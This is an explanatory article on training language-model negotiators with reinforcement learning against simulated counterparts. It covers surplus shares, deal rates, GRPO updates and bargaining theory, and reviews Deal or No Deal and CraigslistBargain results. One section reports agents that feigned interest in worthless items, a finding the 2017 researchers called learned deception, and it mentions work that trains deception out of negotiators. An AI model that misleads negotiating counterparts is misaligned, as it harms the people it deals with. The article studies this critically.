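# Training language-model negotiators with reinforcement learning on simulated counterparts: own benefit against deals reached

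## Negotiation terms, simulated training and how results are scored

Reinforcement learning can teach a language model to negotiate by trial and error. The model, called the agent, holds thousands of practice negotiations. A program scores each outcome with a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make conversations with high rewards more likely. Researchers have trained negotiators this way since at least 2017, often using the agent's own gain as the reward and nearly always with another model playing the other party. An agent that learns to demand more may earn more from each deal but close fewer deals, so evaluations need to measure both.

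A seller lists a bottle of cologne at $70. The seller's cost is $23.24, the buyer's budget is $56, and neither side knows the other's limit. The item comes from an experiment on training buyers in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The two limits are reservation prices: the most a buyer will pay and the least a seller will accept. Any price from $23.24 to $56 leaves both sides at least as well off as no deal, and negotiation researchers call this range the zone of possible agreement. Its width, $32.76, is the surplus, the total gain that a deal can create. The list price is above the buyer's budget, but it gives the seller a high figure to start from.

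Within the range, the price determines only how the $32.76 is split. At $40, the buyer gains $16 and the seller $16.76. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) expresses the buyer's share of the surplus as (b − p)/(b − s), where b is the buyer's reservation price, s the seller's and p the agreed price. The seller gets the rest, (p − s)/(b − s). A price of $40 gives the buyer 49% of the surplus, $30 gives 79%, and $56 gives nothing. The measure covers only negotiations that end in a deal.

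A negotiation can also end in a walkaway, when one party leaves or the turn limit is reached before anyone accepts. Both sides then gain zero. In the cologne example, they would lose the chance to divide $32.76. If the buyer's budget were $20, a walkaway would be the right outcome, because no price could suit both sides. Bergemann and colleagues mix the two situations, with a possible gain from trade in about 65% of their scenarios, so that an agent has to learn when to leave as well as how to haggle.

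### Practising on a simulated counterpart

Training changes the agent's dialogue policy, the rule that determines what it says or offers next given the conversation so far. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a map from what the agent knows (the history, its own limit, its beliefs about the other side) to an action. In a language model, the network itself is the policy. It gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes a message by drawing one token after another from those probabilities.

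Many projects begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example dialogues without rewarding the outcome. The model learns the format and a plausible way of making offers, but it learns to favour a $30 purchase over a $55 one only if the examples already show that preference.

In the reinforcement learning loop, a program draws a product and gives each side its private limit. The agent and the simulated counterpart (a model that plays the other negotiator) take turns writing messages, starting with the agent, until one side accepts or quits or the turns run out. The program then computes the reward from the final price. For a buyer trained on its own gain, the reward could be its share of the surplus, with zero for a walkaway. The algorithm adjusts the agent's weights, and the updated agent plays the next batch of negotiations. In Liu and colleagues' setup, each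 update uses 512 negotiations, eight for each of 64 products, and each negotiation lasts at most six rounds.

The price is hard to extract from ordinary conversation because a figure may be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues therefore have the agent submit binding offers through separate software commands and use free text only for persuasion. Liu and colleagues have each side end its message with a labelled action. In both designs, the agent can also reason in text that the counterpart never sees.

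Training with people would be slow. Liu and colleagues run 60 updates, or about 30,700 negotiations. If each took five minutes, human sellers would spend some 2,560 hours on a single training run, and any change to the reward would mean starting again. In *MIMESIS*, a paper on simulated users, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note more generally that human conversations are expensive to collect and hard to reproduce or scale up. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) note that reinforcement learning needs many trial interactions, and trace the use of simulated users back to early work on learning dialogue policies. Repeatability is probably the least obvious advantage. A simulator can start the same cologne negotiation eight times with no memory of the earlier attempts, which a human seller cannot do.

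The drawback is that the agent learns what works on the simulator. Three kinds of counterpart are common.

The first kind of simulated counterpart is a model that imitates human dialogues. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which pairs of people divided a few books, hats and balls, trained a model to imitate them, and let the agent practise against it. The model's replies are based on how people really bargained, but it has much less relevant data to draw on when the agent makes demands that nobody in those conversations made.

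A general-purpose language model can also act as the counterpart, following written instructions that give it a role, a cost and some rules. This approach requires no human dialogues. Liu and colleagues build their seller this way, and Bergemann and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4.1. However, developers train assistant models to be helpful, and Phan and colleagues describe them as overly cooperative and explicit compared with real users, so they train their own simulator on human conversations. Prompted models also break rules. Liu and colleagues' software intercepts any seller message that violates the cost limit, since otherwise the buyer could learn to profit from the seller's mistakes.

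In self-play, the counterpart is a copy of the agent that either stays frozen or keeps learning alongside it. Bergemann and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a fixed opponent: the same offer keeps earning roughly the same reward throughout training, and two models that adapt to each other can settle into degenerate habits.

Real setups can fit more than one of these categories. In Lewis and colleagues' work, the fixed counterpart imitates people, but the agent also started from that same model. Liu and colleagues' seller follows instructions, but it uses the same underlying model as the untrained buyer.

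### From a reward to an update

A single number arrives at the end of the conversation, and the algorithm has to turn it into changes in the probability of hundreds of tokens. Policy gradient methods do this in a blunt way. If the dialogue went better than usual, they make everything the agent said in it a little more likely; if it went worse, a little less likely. REINFORCE is the simplest version. Leaving out a discount factor that Lewis and colleagues use to give later tokens more weight, the formula is:

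∇J(θ) = E[ (r − μ) × Σₜ ∇ log πθ(xₜ | hₜ) ]

Here θ is the agent's weights, J is its expected reward and E is an average over dialogues. The agent's t-th token is xₜ, and hₜ is all the input available to the agent when it produced that token. The policy πθ gives the token's probability, so moving the weights along the gradient ∇ log πθ makes that token more likely. The factor in front sets the size and sign of the step, where r is the reward for this dialogue and μ is a running average of past rewards. The sum covers only the agent's own tokens, because the counterpart's words are part of the environment.

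Suppose the running average is 0.40. A cologne deal at $30, with a reward of 0.79, gets a weight of +0.39, and a walkaway gets −0.40. Training then makes every token in the failed conversation less likely, including a good opening line. Such errors average out only over many dialogues, which is one reason training needs so many dialogues.

A running average over all products has another defect, since some negotiations are simply harder than others. A 40% share may be excellent against a stubborn seller and poor against a soft one. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* for mathematical problems, deals with this by running a group of attempts from the same starting point and comparing them with one another. Each attempt i receives an advantage:

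Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The advantage replaces r − μ and applies to every token the agent wrote in that attempt. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect; GRPO uses the group average instead. The full GRPO objective also limits how much a single update can gain from shifting a token's probability. It usually includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Bergemann and colleagues keep this penalty to preserve the quality of the language, while Liu and colleagues set it to zero.

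In a hypothetical group of eight attempts at the cologne negotiation, two end in walkaways, two in deals with a buyer's share of 0.2 (a price of about $49.45), two with 0.4 ($42.90) and two with 0.6 ($36.34). The mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. The walkaways get an advantage of −1.34, and the deals get −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, in increasing order of the buyer's share. The update therefore makes the $49.45 deals less likely, although each left the buyer $6.55 better off than no deal. It discourages the walkaways three times as strongly.

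If all eight attempts end in walkaways, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. (Bergemann and colleagues add 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that the update depends on the spread of rewards within a group.

### Deal rate, gain per deal and expected benefit

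Three quantities describe how well a trained agent does. The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. The gain per deal is the agent's average gain over those agreements only, in money or as a surplus share. The expected benefit is its average gain over all negotiations, counting each walkaway as zero. They obey a simple identity, which Zhang and colleagues state in terms of expected utility:

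expected benefit = deal rate × gain per deal

The average gain per negotiation equals the fraction of negotiations that closed, multiplied by the total gain divided by the number that closed.

In a hypothetical example, two buyer agents each negotiate for the cologne 100 times. Agent A holds out for $30 and fails to reach a deal 50 times, while Agent B settles for $38 and fails 10 times.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
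|---|---|---|
| Price in each deal | $30 | $38 |
| Gain per deal | $26 | $18 |
| Surplus share | 79% | 55% |
| Deal rate | 50% | 90% |
| Expected benefit | $13.00 | $16.20 |

Agent B earns $1,620 over the hundred negotiations and Agent A earns $1,300, even though Agent A does much better on both gain per deal and surplus share. At the prices it negotiates, Agent A would have to close 63 deals instead of 50 to catch up. The difference is larger for the seller, who gains about $1,328 in total from Agent B and $338 from Agent A. How much a tougher demand lowers the deal rate depends on what the counterpart will accept, so the analysis needs a formal model of the counterpart's hidden limit.

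The deal rate alone misleads just as easily. A buyer that always offers $55 might close all 100 deals and earn $100 in total. Lei (2026) makes the same point about sellers in *PrefBench*, a benchmark for pricing agents. One seller can close many deals by charging low prices, while another protects its margin and loses more customers. Lei therefore uses profit as the main score, counting no deal as zero, and reports the deal rate beside it. Lewis and colleagues (2017) had already reported two scores for each agent, one over all dialogues and one over only those that ended in agreement.

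The raw deal rate, the share of all negotiations that end in a deal, does not distinguish mutually beneficial deals from harmful ones. If 65 of 100 negotiations allow a mutually beneficial deal, an agent that closes exactly those 65 has a raw deal rate of 65%. An agent that misses 20 of them but agrees to 20 deals in the other 35, where any deal must leave one side worse off, has the same rate. For this reason, Liu and colleagues calculate the deal rate only over negotiations in which both sides could gain, and Bergemann and colleagues report the two kinds of negotiation separately.

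Penalties also make average reward differ from expected benefit, which is the deal rate multiplied by the gain per deal. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses a reward of −1 when the agent violates its instructions and 0 when no deal results, but averages its surplus measure over completed deals only. Whenever violations occur in such a setup, the average reward falls below the expected benefit, though the two remain closely related.

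Another common measure is the sale-to-list ratio, which describes how close the final price came to one side's target. For a seller, *FishBargain* (Kong et al., 2025) divides the deal price minus the seller's lowest price by the list price minus that lowest price, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. (The paper describes a higher value as better for the buyer, but the formula rises with the price.) With the cologne at $30, the ratio is 14%, while the seller's surplus share is 21%. The ratio is lower because it uses the $70 list price, which is more than this buyer could pay. Even at $56, where the seller takes the whole surplus, the ratio is only 70%.

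For a buyer, the scale runs the other way, from the list price down to the buyer's target. An example dialogue in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023) has a list price of 150, a deal at 145 and a ratio of 0.3333, which fits a target of 135. *Planning with Diffusion Models for Target-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2025) sets the ratio to zero when the parties reach no deal. An average that includes these zeros combines the deal rate with the gain per deal, so a drop in it could mean worse prices, more negotiations ending without a deal, or both.

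## Why asking for more can mean fewer deals

The trade-off already appears in the shortest possible negotiation. A buyer who values an item at b offers a price p, and the seller accepts or walks away. A seller who cares only about money accepts any price at or above its reservation price. The buyer cannot see that price but may know how such prices vary from seller to seller. Let A(p) be the probability that a seller accepts p, which here is the deal rate. The buyer's expected benefit is then:

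expected benefit = (b − p) × A(p)

Raising the offer by a dollar has two effects. The buyer pays an extra dollar to every seller who would have accepted anyway, which costs it A(p) on average. In return, it wins over the sellers whose reservation prices fall within that dollar. Their share is A′(p), the slope of the acceptance curve, and each of those deals is worth b − p. At the best offer, the two effects cancel:

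(b − p) × A′(p) = A(p)

A buyer who offers its full value b gains nothing from a deal, so its best offer p is below b. Sellers whose reservation prices lie between p and b refuse this offer, even though some price would have suited both sides. Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026), in *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, study this kind of offer and describe the buyer as accepting a lower probability of trade in exchange for more profit per trade.

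Liu and colleagues call the tension between claiming value and securing a deal the negotiator's dilemma, a term they take from David Lax and James Sebenius. The original idea is broader: when there are several issues to settle, being open about priorities helps both sides find a better deal but also gives the other side something to exploit. When price is the only issue, the main value the two sides can create together comes from reaching a deal.

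### A worked example

Suppose the buyer values the item at $100 and sellers' reservation prices are uniformly distributed between $20 and $80. The buyer and any seller could both gain from a deal, and an offer of p dollars in that range succeeds with probability (p − 20)/60.

| Offer | Deal rate | Buyer's gain per deal | Buyer's expected benefit | Seller's expected gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
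| $40 | 33% | $60 | $20.00 | $3.33 | $23.33 |
| $60 | 67% | $40 | $26.67 | $13.33 | $40.00 |
| $80 | 100% | $20 | $20.00 | $30.00 | $50.00 |

The condition above becomes 100 − p = p − 20, so the best offer is $60, and a third of sellers refuse it. Raising the offer to $80 would add $10 to the joint gain but leave the buyer $6.67 worse off. Lowering it to $40 would hurt both sides. The trade-off disappears only if the buyer values the item at $140 or more, because the buyer would then offer $80 and close every deal.

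The best offer also depends on the choice of reward. If the buyer maximised its expected share of the surplus instead of its profit in dollars, its best offer would be about $70.60, which would close 84% of deals. Maximising the share gives more weight to deals with little surplus to divide, which are the ones with the most reluctant sellers.

Suppose a developer trains the buyer on simulated sellers whose reservation prices are uniform between $0 and $40. The best offer to them is $40, which closes every deal and earns $60 per negotiation. These results show no sign of a problem. Against the real sellers, the same offer closes a third of deals and earns $20 per negotiation, when a $60 offer would have earned $26.67. The buyer still gains $60 per deal, so the drop from $60 to $20 per negotiation comes entirely from the lower deal rate.

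Simulated sellers can also be too tough. If their reservation prices are all $20 below the real ones, the buyer learns to offer $50. If they are all $20 above, it learns to offer $70. Against real sellers, both offers earn the buyer an average of $25 per negotiation, but the $50 offer closes 50% of deals and the $70 offer closes 83%. Two agents can therefore have the same expected benefit but differ widely in how many deals they reach.

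### How GRPO learns to demand more

Consider a group of eight practice dialogues about one product. In four of them the agent is demanding: two end in deals worth a surplus share of 0.8, and two end in walkaways. In the other four it is mild and closes every time for a share of 0.3. (A simulated seller's replies are partly random, so the same demand can work in one dialogue and fail in the next.)

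The group's mean reward is 0.35 and its standard deviation is about 0.287. Each demanding deal gets an advantage of +1.57, each walkaway −1.22 and each mild deal −0.17. These advantages sum to +0.70 for the demanding style and −0.70 for the mild style, so the update favours the demanding style, even though that style closes half as many deals.

The update favors the demanding style because it earns an average of 0.4 per negotiation, compared with 0.3 for the mild style. If the two demanding deals had been worth less than 0.6 each, the update would have favored the mild style. The deal rate affects the update only through the average reward.

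Dividing by the standard deviation rescales all eight advantages in a group alike, so it cannot change which style gains within that group. It can change which style gains across groups, because, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out, the division gives some questions more weight than others. In haggling, this could make an agent too demanding. In Bergemann and colleagues' setup, for example, all the dialogues in a group have the same item and the same two reservation prices, so the agent tries different offers on one seller.

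Suppose the buyer in the worked example offers $55 in half of each group's dialogues and $60 in the other half. The $60 offer earns slightly more on average, $26.67 against $26.25. But 35 in every 60 sellers would accept either offer, and with them the $55 offer earns $5 more. Only 5 in every 60 would accept $60 and refuse $55, and with them the $60 offer earns $40 more. After the division, the $5 difference counts for as much as the $40 one, because in both cases the better offer gets +1 and the worse gets −1. The $55 offer is the better one in seven times as many groups, so training pushes the buyer towards it, even though this tougher demand earns less on average. This calculation assumes a seller with a strict cutoff, and the randomness of real dialogues would weaken the effect. Still, an agent trained with GRPO has not necessarily found the most profitable level of demand.

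### Three causes of lost deals

Agents lose some deals because risking them for a better price earns more on average. The buyer who offers $60 loses a third of its deals, but it would earn less overall if it raised its offer to close more of them. Further training will not recover these deals, because the agent already maximizes its reward. A developer who wants more deals has to change the reward. In the worked example, a bonus for each deal raises the buyer's best offer by half the bonus, so a $40 bonus would raise it from $60 to $80.

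An agent trained on simulated sellers that give way too easily learns to make demands that are too tough for real sellers, as Lewis and colleagues found when their 2017 agents negotiated with people. The lost deals benefit nobody, and a milder agent would close more deals and earn more. The remedy is a more realistic simulator. Liu and colleagues block sales below cost, which removes one form of leniency, but a simulated seller can still give way too easily above its cost.

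The agent may also be bad at conceding. It opens with a low offer, which may be sensible, but doesn't raise it when the seller resists, and the turns run out. This happens even against the training simulator. Liu and colleagues report a phase of deadlock between updates 12 and 20, when the buyer's opening offers were lowest and it had not yet learned to support them with arguments.

*Learning to Sell* (2026), which trains a seller with several products, reports a similar dip. The deal rate fell over the first 20 training steps, then recovered as the agent learned to make effective counter-offers later in the conversation. The trained seller refused low-margin sales, which let it keep stock for buyers who might pay more. Its reward was 0.309 higher than that of GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, which had the highest deal rate of the untrained models compared but accepted some poor offers.

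To tell these causes apart, a developer can test a version of the agent that asks for less. If this version earns less with people than the original, the lost deals were probably worth risking. If it earns more with people but less in simulation, the simulated counterparts are too lenient. If it earns more in both, the original agent has probably not learned to bargain well.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

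Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that better bargaining rules cannot, in general, save every worthwhile deal. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item. The valuations are independent, each can fall anywhere in a known interval, and the two intervals overlap. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain.

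Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that a trade happens if and only if the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or one party takes part at an expected loss. The theorem covers any procedure in which both sides play equilibrium strategies, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. It therefore still holds when the parties can make repeated offers or talk freely.

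Both sides gain by exaggerating. A keen buyer wants to look reluctant, and so does a seller with low costs. A procedure that always finds the worthwhile deals has to reward both of them for honesty, and those rewards cost more than the deals create, so a subsidy has to cover the shortfall. If both valuations are uniformly distributed between $0 and $100, the subsidy must average at least $16.67 per negotiation, which equals the expected gain from trade.

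For the same case, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best any unsubsidised procedure can do is to trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least $25. In one procedure that achieves this, both sides name a price simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. By calculation, it closes 56% of the worthwhile deals but captures 84% of the possible gains, because the deals it loses are the ones with the smallest gains. A single offer from the buyer closes 50% and captures 75%.

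We should therefore not expect two skilled agents that each maximise their own gain to close every worthwhile deal when their possible limits overlap. Bergemann and colleagues use scenarios with overlapping limits, and they cite the theorem as context for the gains that even their strongest agents leave unrealised.

However, the theorem does not limit the deal rate in every test. It does not cover the worked example, where the buyer's value is always $100 and no seller needs more than $80. A fixed price of $90 would close every deal there, so the lost third of deals comes entirely from the buyer's power to name the price. Language models also do not necessarily play equilibrium strategies. In Bergemann and colleagues' comparison of untrained models, OpenAI's o3 had the highest surplus share and deal rate. A deal rate near 100% is possible, but it may mean one side gives away more than it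 has to.

The theorem also assumes that the parties are risk-neutral. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk. An agent whose reward is its profit in dollars is risk-neutral, so this kind of training builds in that assumption.

A platform can recover some of the lost deals by setting a minimum offer. Dobzinski and Shaulker prove that some minimum always secures at least 74.6% of the greatest possible welfare, while unrestricted buyer offers guarantee only about 63%. Welfare here means the item's value to whoever ends up with it, so when a worthwhile deal fails, the item's value to the seller still counts. A minimum also shuts some buyers out. In the worked example, an $80 minimum would lead the $100 buyer to close every deal, but a buyer who valued the item at $70 could no longer buy. Without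 the minimum, that buyer would offer $45 and buy from 42% of sellers.

### What one offer leaves out

Chang (2020) notes in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that one-round bargaining is the ultimatum game, in which the party making the offer has all the power. With a second round, the advantage passes to the other party.

Repeated offers can also weaken the trade-off. Suppose the buyer in the worked example offers $40, then $60, then $80, and each seller accepts the first offer that covers its reservation price. The buyer closes every deal and earns $40 on average, more than any single offer could bring. Bergemann and colleagues describe sequential offers as a form of price discrimination in which the final price depends on how long the other side resists. They also cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices.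 The tactic works less well on a seller who expects the higher offers, since anyone willing to take $40 would gain by waiting for $80. A simulated seller that doesn't anticipate them would make the tactic look better than it is.

The model also treats A(p) as fixed, although what the agent says can change it. A persuasive argument can make more sellers accept the same price, which raises both the deal rate and the agent's benefit. An offer that seems unfair can have the opposite effect, because people sometimes refuse such offers even when accepting would leave them better off. If every seller in the example insisted on $10 more than its reservation price, the buyer's best offer would rise to $65, but it would close only 58% of deals and earn $20.42 on average. A buyer trained on sellers who accept any profit would still offer $60 and close half.

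Reputation matters when the parties may meet again or hear about each other. A reward computed separately for each dialogue leaves out any future harm from driving a hard bargain and any future benefit from refusing a bad deal. Chang trained agents that bargained without language, and some learned to make threats that would have hurt them to carry out. Classical game theory treats such threats as not credible, but the agents' threats forced fairer splits. Chang compares this behavior to reputation-based strategies in evolutionary game theory.

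## Deal or No Deal in 2017: more points from the simulator, fewer deals with people

Training a free-text negotiator on a simulated counterpart goes back to Lewis and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook's AI research lab. Earlier automated negotiators translated each message into a symbolic move and learned to choose among the moves. The Facebook agent learned to read messages, decide what to do and write replies within a single model. It predates large language models and consisted of a few small recurrent networks with no pretraining, which learned all their English from people negotiating over books, hats and balls.

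### The game

Two players see the same pool of five to seven items. Each player has private point values for the items, which add up to 10 across the pool. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so the players can't both score 10. They chat until one of them marks the deal as done, and then each separately enters the division they think they agreed on. If the entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns, a player may also end the game without a deal, and both score zero.

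In one human dialogue, the players had three books, two hats and a ball to divide. The first player valued each book at 1 point, each hat at 3 and the ball at 1, while the second valued them at 2, 1 and 2. They agreed that the first player would get two books and both hats, scoring 8, and the second would get a book and the ball, scoring 4. If the first player had taken only the hats, the scores would have been 6 and 8. Unlike with the cologne, the total is therefore not fixed, and a player who keeps talking may find a division that is better for both.

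Lewis and colleagues collected their 5,808 dialogues on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They paid workers $0.15 per dialogue, with a $0.05 bonus for a maximum score. Pairs of people reached a deal 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points.

### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

In the first stage, the model learned to predict both the words of these dialogues and the final division. Each dialogue provided two training examples, one from each player's side. The resulting agent wrote fluent English but was, in the researchers' words, "overly willing to compromise".

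In the second stage, the agent negotiated against a frozen copy of this imitator, and REINFORCE adjusted the agent's weights according to the points it scored. The researchers had tried updating both sides, but the two models drifted away from human language. Later projects have returned to training both negotiators at once. Even with a frozen partner, the researchers didn't rely on the reward alone to keep the English intact, and they added one imitation update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. This stage used 4,086 simulated conversations, about an eighth as many as Liu and colleagues' training run in 2026.

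The researchers also tried dialogue rollouts, a way of planning ahead that needs no further training. The imitation model had learned to predict both players' messages, so it could simulate the rest of a conversation. Before each reply, the agent drafted ten candidate messages, simulated five complete endings for each, and sent the candidate with the highest average score. It weighted each ending by the probability the model assigned to the final division, because players earned nothing if the divisions they entered didn't match.

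In an example from Lewis and colleagues, the partner offers the agent one book and wants everything else. Accepting earns the agent 1 point in both simulated endings. If the agent refuses and demands all three hats, the simulated partner agrees in one ending, which earns the agent 9 points, and offers two hats in the other, which earns it 6. The agent refuses because refusing averages 7.5 points.

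### The same agents against the simulator and against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents on new items and values, first against the imitator and then against people on Mechanical Turk, who believed they were talking to other people. The score is the expected benefit in points.

| Agent | Score, simulator | Points per deal, simulator | Deal rate, simulator | Score, people | Points per deal, people | Deal rate, people |
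|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 6.2 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 6.2 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 7.9 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 6.4 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 | 7.9 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 7.1 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.3 | 8.8 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 8.0 | 57.2% |

In the simulator, reinforcement learning raised the score from 5.4 to 7.1 and the deal rate from 87.9% to 89.9%, so a developer who looked only at these results would see no trade-off. With people, the deal rate fell by nine percentage points, while points per deal rose only from 6.2 to 6.4, compared with a rise of 1.7 in simulation. The imitation agent therefore earned 0.765 × 6.2 = 4.7 points per negotiation, and the reinforcement-learning agent earned 0.673 × 6.4 = 4.3.

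The imitation agent is in effect a milder version of the trained agent. It earned less than the trained agent in simulation but more with people, which suggests that the simulated counterpart concedes too easily.

With rollouts added, the trained agent made the best deals, at 8.0 points each, but it reached a deal in only 57.2% of its negotiations. It would have needed about 65% to match the overall score of the imitation agent with rollouts, which was the highest with people. The paper doesn't test why rollouts alone lost fewer deals than reinforcement learning did, but I suspect it's because rollouts only choose among messages that the imitator would plausibly have written, whereas reinforcement learning changes what the model writes.

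In the paper's introduction, Lewis and colleagues say that reinforcement learning outperforms imitation in negotiations with people. That is true of points per deal, but not of the score over all dialogues. They also note that the trained agent with rollouts outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2. The plain imitation agent had earned about as much, 4.7, but its human partners had scored 5.8. The trained agent therefore outscored its partners because they earned 1.6 points less than the imitation agent's partners. In the announcement on Facebook's engineering blog, the researchers wrote that their best agent "matched" human negotiators, and left out the lower deal rate.

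The paper doesn't report a margin of error or the number of dialogues with people. If each agent had a couple of hundred dialogues, chance could easily explain a gap of 0.4 points, but not a fall in the deal rate from 76.5% to 57.2%.

### Why people walked away

Lewis and colleagues attributed the lost deals to aggressive tactics. The trained agent with rollouts took 7.2 turns per dialogue with people, compared with 5.3 for the imitation agent, and the agents that pursued points tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The imitation agent usually gave in, but people often preferred zero points to giving in to an opponent who wouldn't compromise. Later researchers tested this explanation with selfish and fair agents.

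Misunderstandings may have added to the failures, because the deal rate counts only dialogues in which both sides entered the same division. The trained agent with rollouts made misunderstandings more likely by opening messages with "Deal" or "I agree" and then making a counter-offer. The testers' pay may also have discouraged deals. If they worked on the same terms as the people who wrote the original dialogues, they earned a bonus only for a maximal score, so refusing a poor split cost them nothing.

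*Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017), a follow-up on the same game, ran 1,415 new dialogues with people, using a more carefully tuned version of the word-by-word model. This time reinforcement learning raised the score with people from 5.30 to 6.01, and rollouts raised it to 6.99. The paper gives no deal rates, so the gain could come from better terms, more deals or both. Yarats and Lewis also built a model that first picks an intent and then words it, and applied reinforcement learning only to the choice of intent. This agent repeated a message in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% when reinforcement learning changed the whole model.

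The effect of training also depends on the model's starting point. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a version of the game by having it play itself and fine-tuning it on the dialogues that scored above average. The untrained model got the rules wrong and reached a deal with people only 13.3% of the time. After ten rounds of training it reached 76.5%, and its score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. Nearly all of that gain came from closing more deals, since scores in completed deals with people showed no upward trend over the rounds. The reward was the same as in 2017, the agent's own points with zero for no deal, but here it raised the deal rate because an agent that rarely closes deals has the most to gain from closing them.

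In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues began much as Facebook had, by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 300 of the human dialogues. Two rounds of self-play then raised its score with people from 4.8 to 5.7, so self-play after imitation does not always worsen results with people. Their workers earned $0.20 per point, which gave them a reason to accept a mediocre split.

### Feigned interest in worthless items

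The 2017 paper is best known for concluding that its agents had learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. In one of the numerous cases Lewis and colleagues found, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and four books and a ball were worth nothing. The agent opened by offering the ball in return for everything else. When the person refused, it gave up the books and asked for just the hats. The person accepted and scored 6, and the agent scored 10.

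The behaviour is real, but the evidence for calling it deceit is weak. The paper gives examples but doesn't report how often the behaviour occurred or compare that with how often the imitation agent did the same thing. The researchers note that deceit requires a hypothesis about what the other side believes. Reinforcement learning can produce this pattern without one. If dialogues that open with a large demand and end with a concession score well, the training update makes both messages more likely.

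Liao and colleagues contrast this finding with their own. They had GPT-4 label messages that misstated the player's values, proposed impossible divisions or contradicted what the two sides had agreed, and the share of such messages fell from 27% to 6% over training. But a player who demands books that are worthless to it does none of these things, so their agents could have feigned interest as often as the 2017 ones. Developers can also train against deception directly. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), which includes Deal or No Deal among its tasks, bases the reward on a measure of how far a speaker misleads the listener. Training reduced deception by 77.6% compared with a standard chat version of the same Llama model.

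### Separating strategy from wording

Reinforcement learning on whole sentences changes both what the agent demands and how it writes, so the lost deals might have come from bad English. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) separated the two. Hand-written rules reduce each incoming message to a rough dialogue act, such as "propose, price 150". A small neural network, the manager, chooses the act to reply with. A third component then finds a suitable human sentence in the training data and fills in the price. Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, so it cannot make the sentences worse.

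To test negotiation in a setting closer to real trade, He and colleagues collected CraigslistBargain, 6,682 dialogues in which pairs of workers haggled over items from 1,402 real Craigslist listings. Both sides see the list price, and the buyer gets a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it. The dialogues are longer than Facebook's dialogues and include offers of free delivery or extra films with a DVD player, as well as personal appeals such as a sick mother. But neither side has a true reservation price, so nobody can tell which failed negotiations should have ended in a deal.

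The researchers trained agents on three rewards, each against a fixed imitator:

- **Utility** is 1 if the agent gets its own target price (for a seller, the list price), 0 at the midpoint between the two targets and −1 at the other side's target.
- **Fairness** is higher the closer the two sides' utilities are.
- **Length** is the number of messages in the dialogue.

With all three, a failed negotiation scores −1. For the utility agent, that makes a walkaway exactly as bad as giving the other side everything it wants. People then bargained with each agent and rated from 1 to 5 how reasonably human its behaviour was. On the Craigslist task, the results were:

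| Training | Deal rate, word by word | Human-likeness, word by word | Deal rate, dialogue acts | Human-likeness, dialogue acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 75% | 3.0 | 84% | 3.3 |
| Utility | 31% | 1.7 | 22% | 2.8 |
| Fairness | 75% | 1.8 | 68% | 3.0 |
| Length | 85% | 1.9 | 40% | 3.0 |

Pairs of people reached a deal 91% of the time and rated each other 4.3.

The separation did protect the language. After training on utility, three sentences made up 81.6% of the word-by-word agent's output, and with each of the other two rewards, three sentences made up all of it. The agents that chose dialogue acts stayed close to their earlier ratings. But the dialogue-act agent trained on utility closed even fewer deals than the word-by-word one, so poor wording can't be the main reason people walked away.

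Both utility agents got their full target price in the deals they closed, an average utility of 1.00. That average must exclude failed negotiations, which would have lowered it. Counting each failure as −1, the act-based agent's average reward with people was 0.22 × 1 − 0.78 × 1 = −0.56. The same system trained only by imitation averaged about −0.11, so reinforcement learning made the agent much worse on the measure it was trained to maximise.

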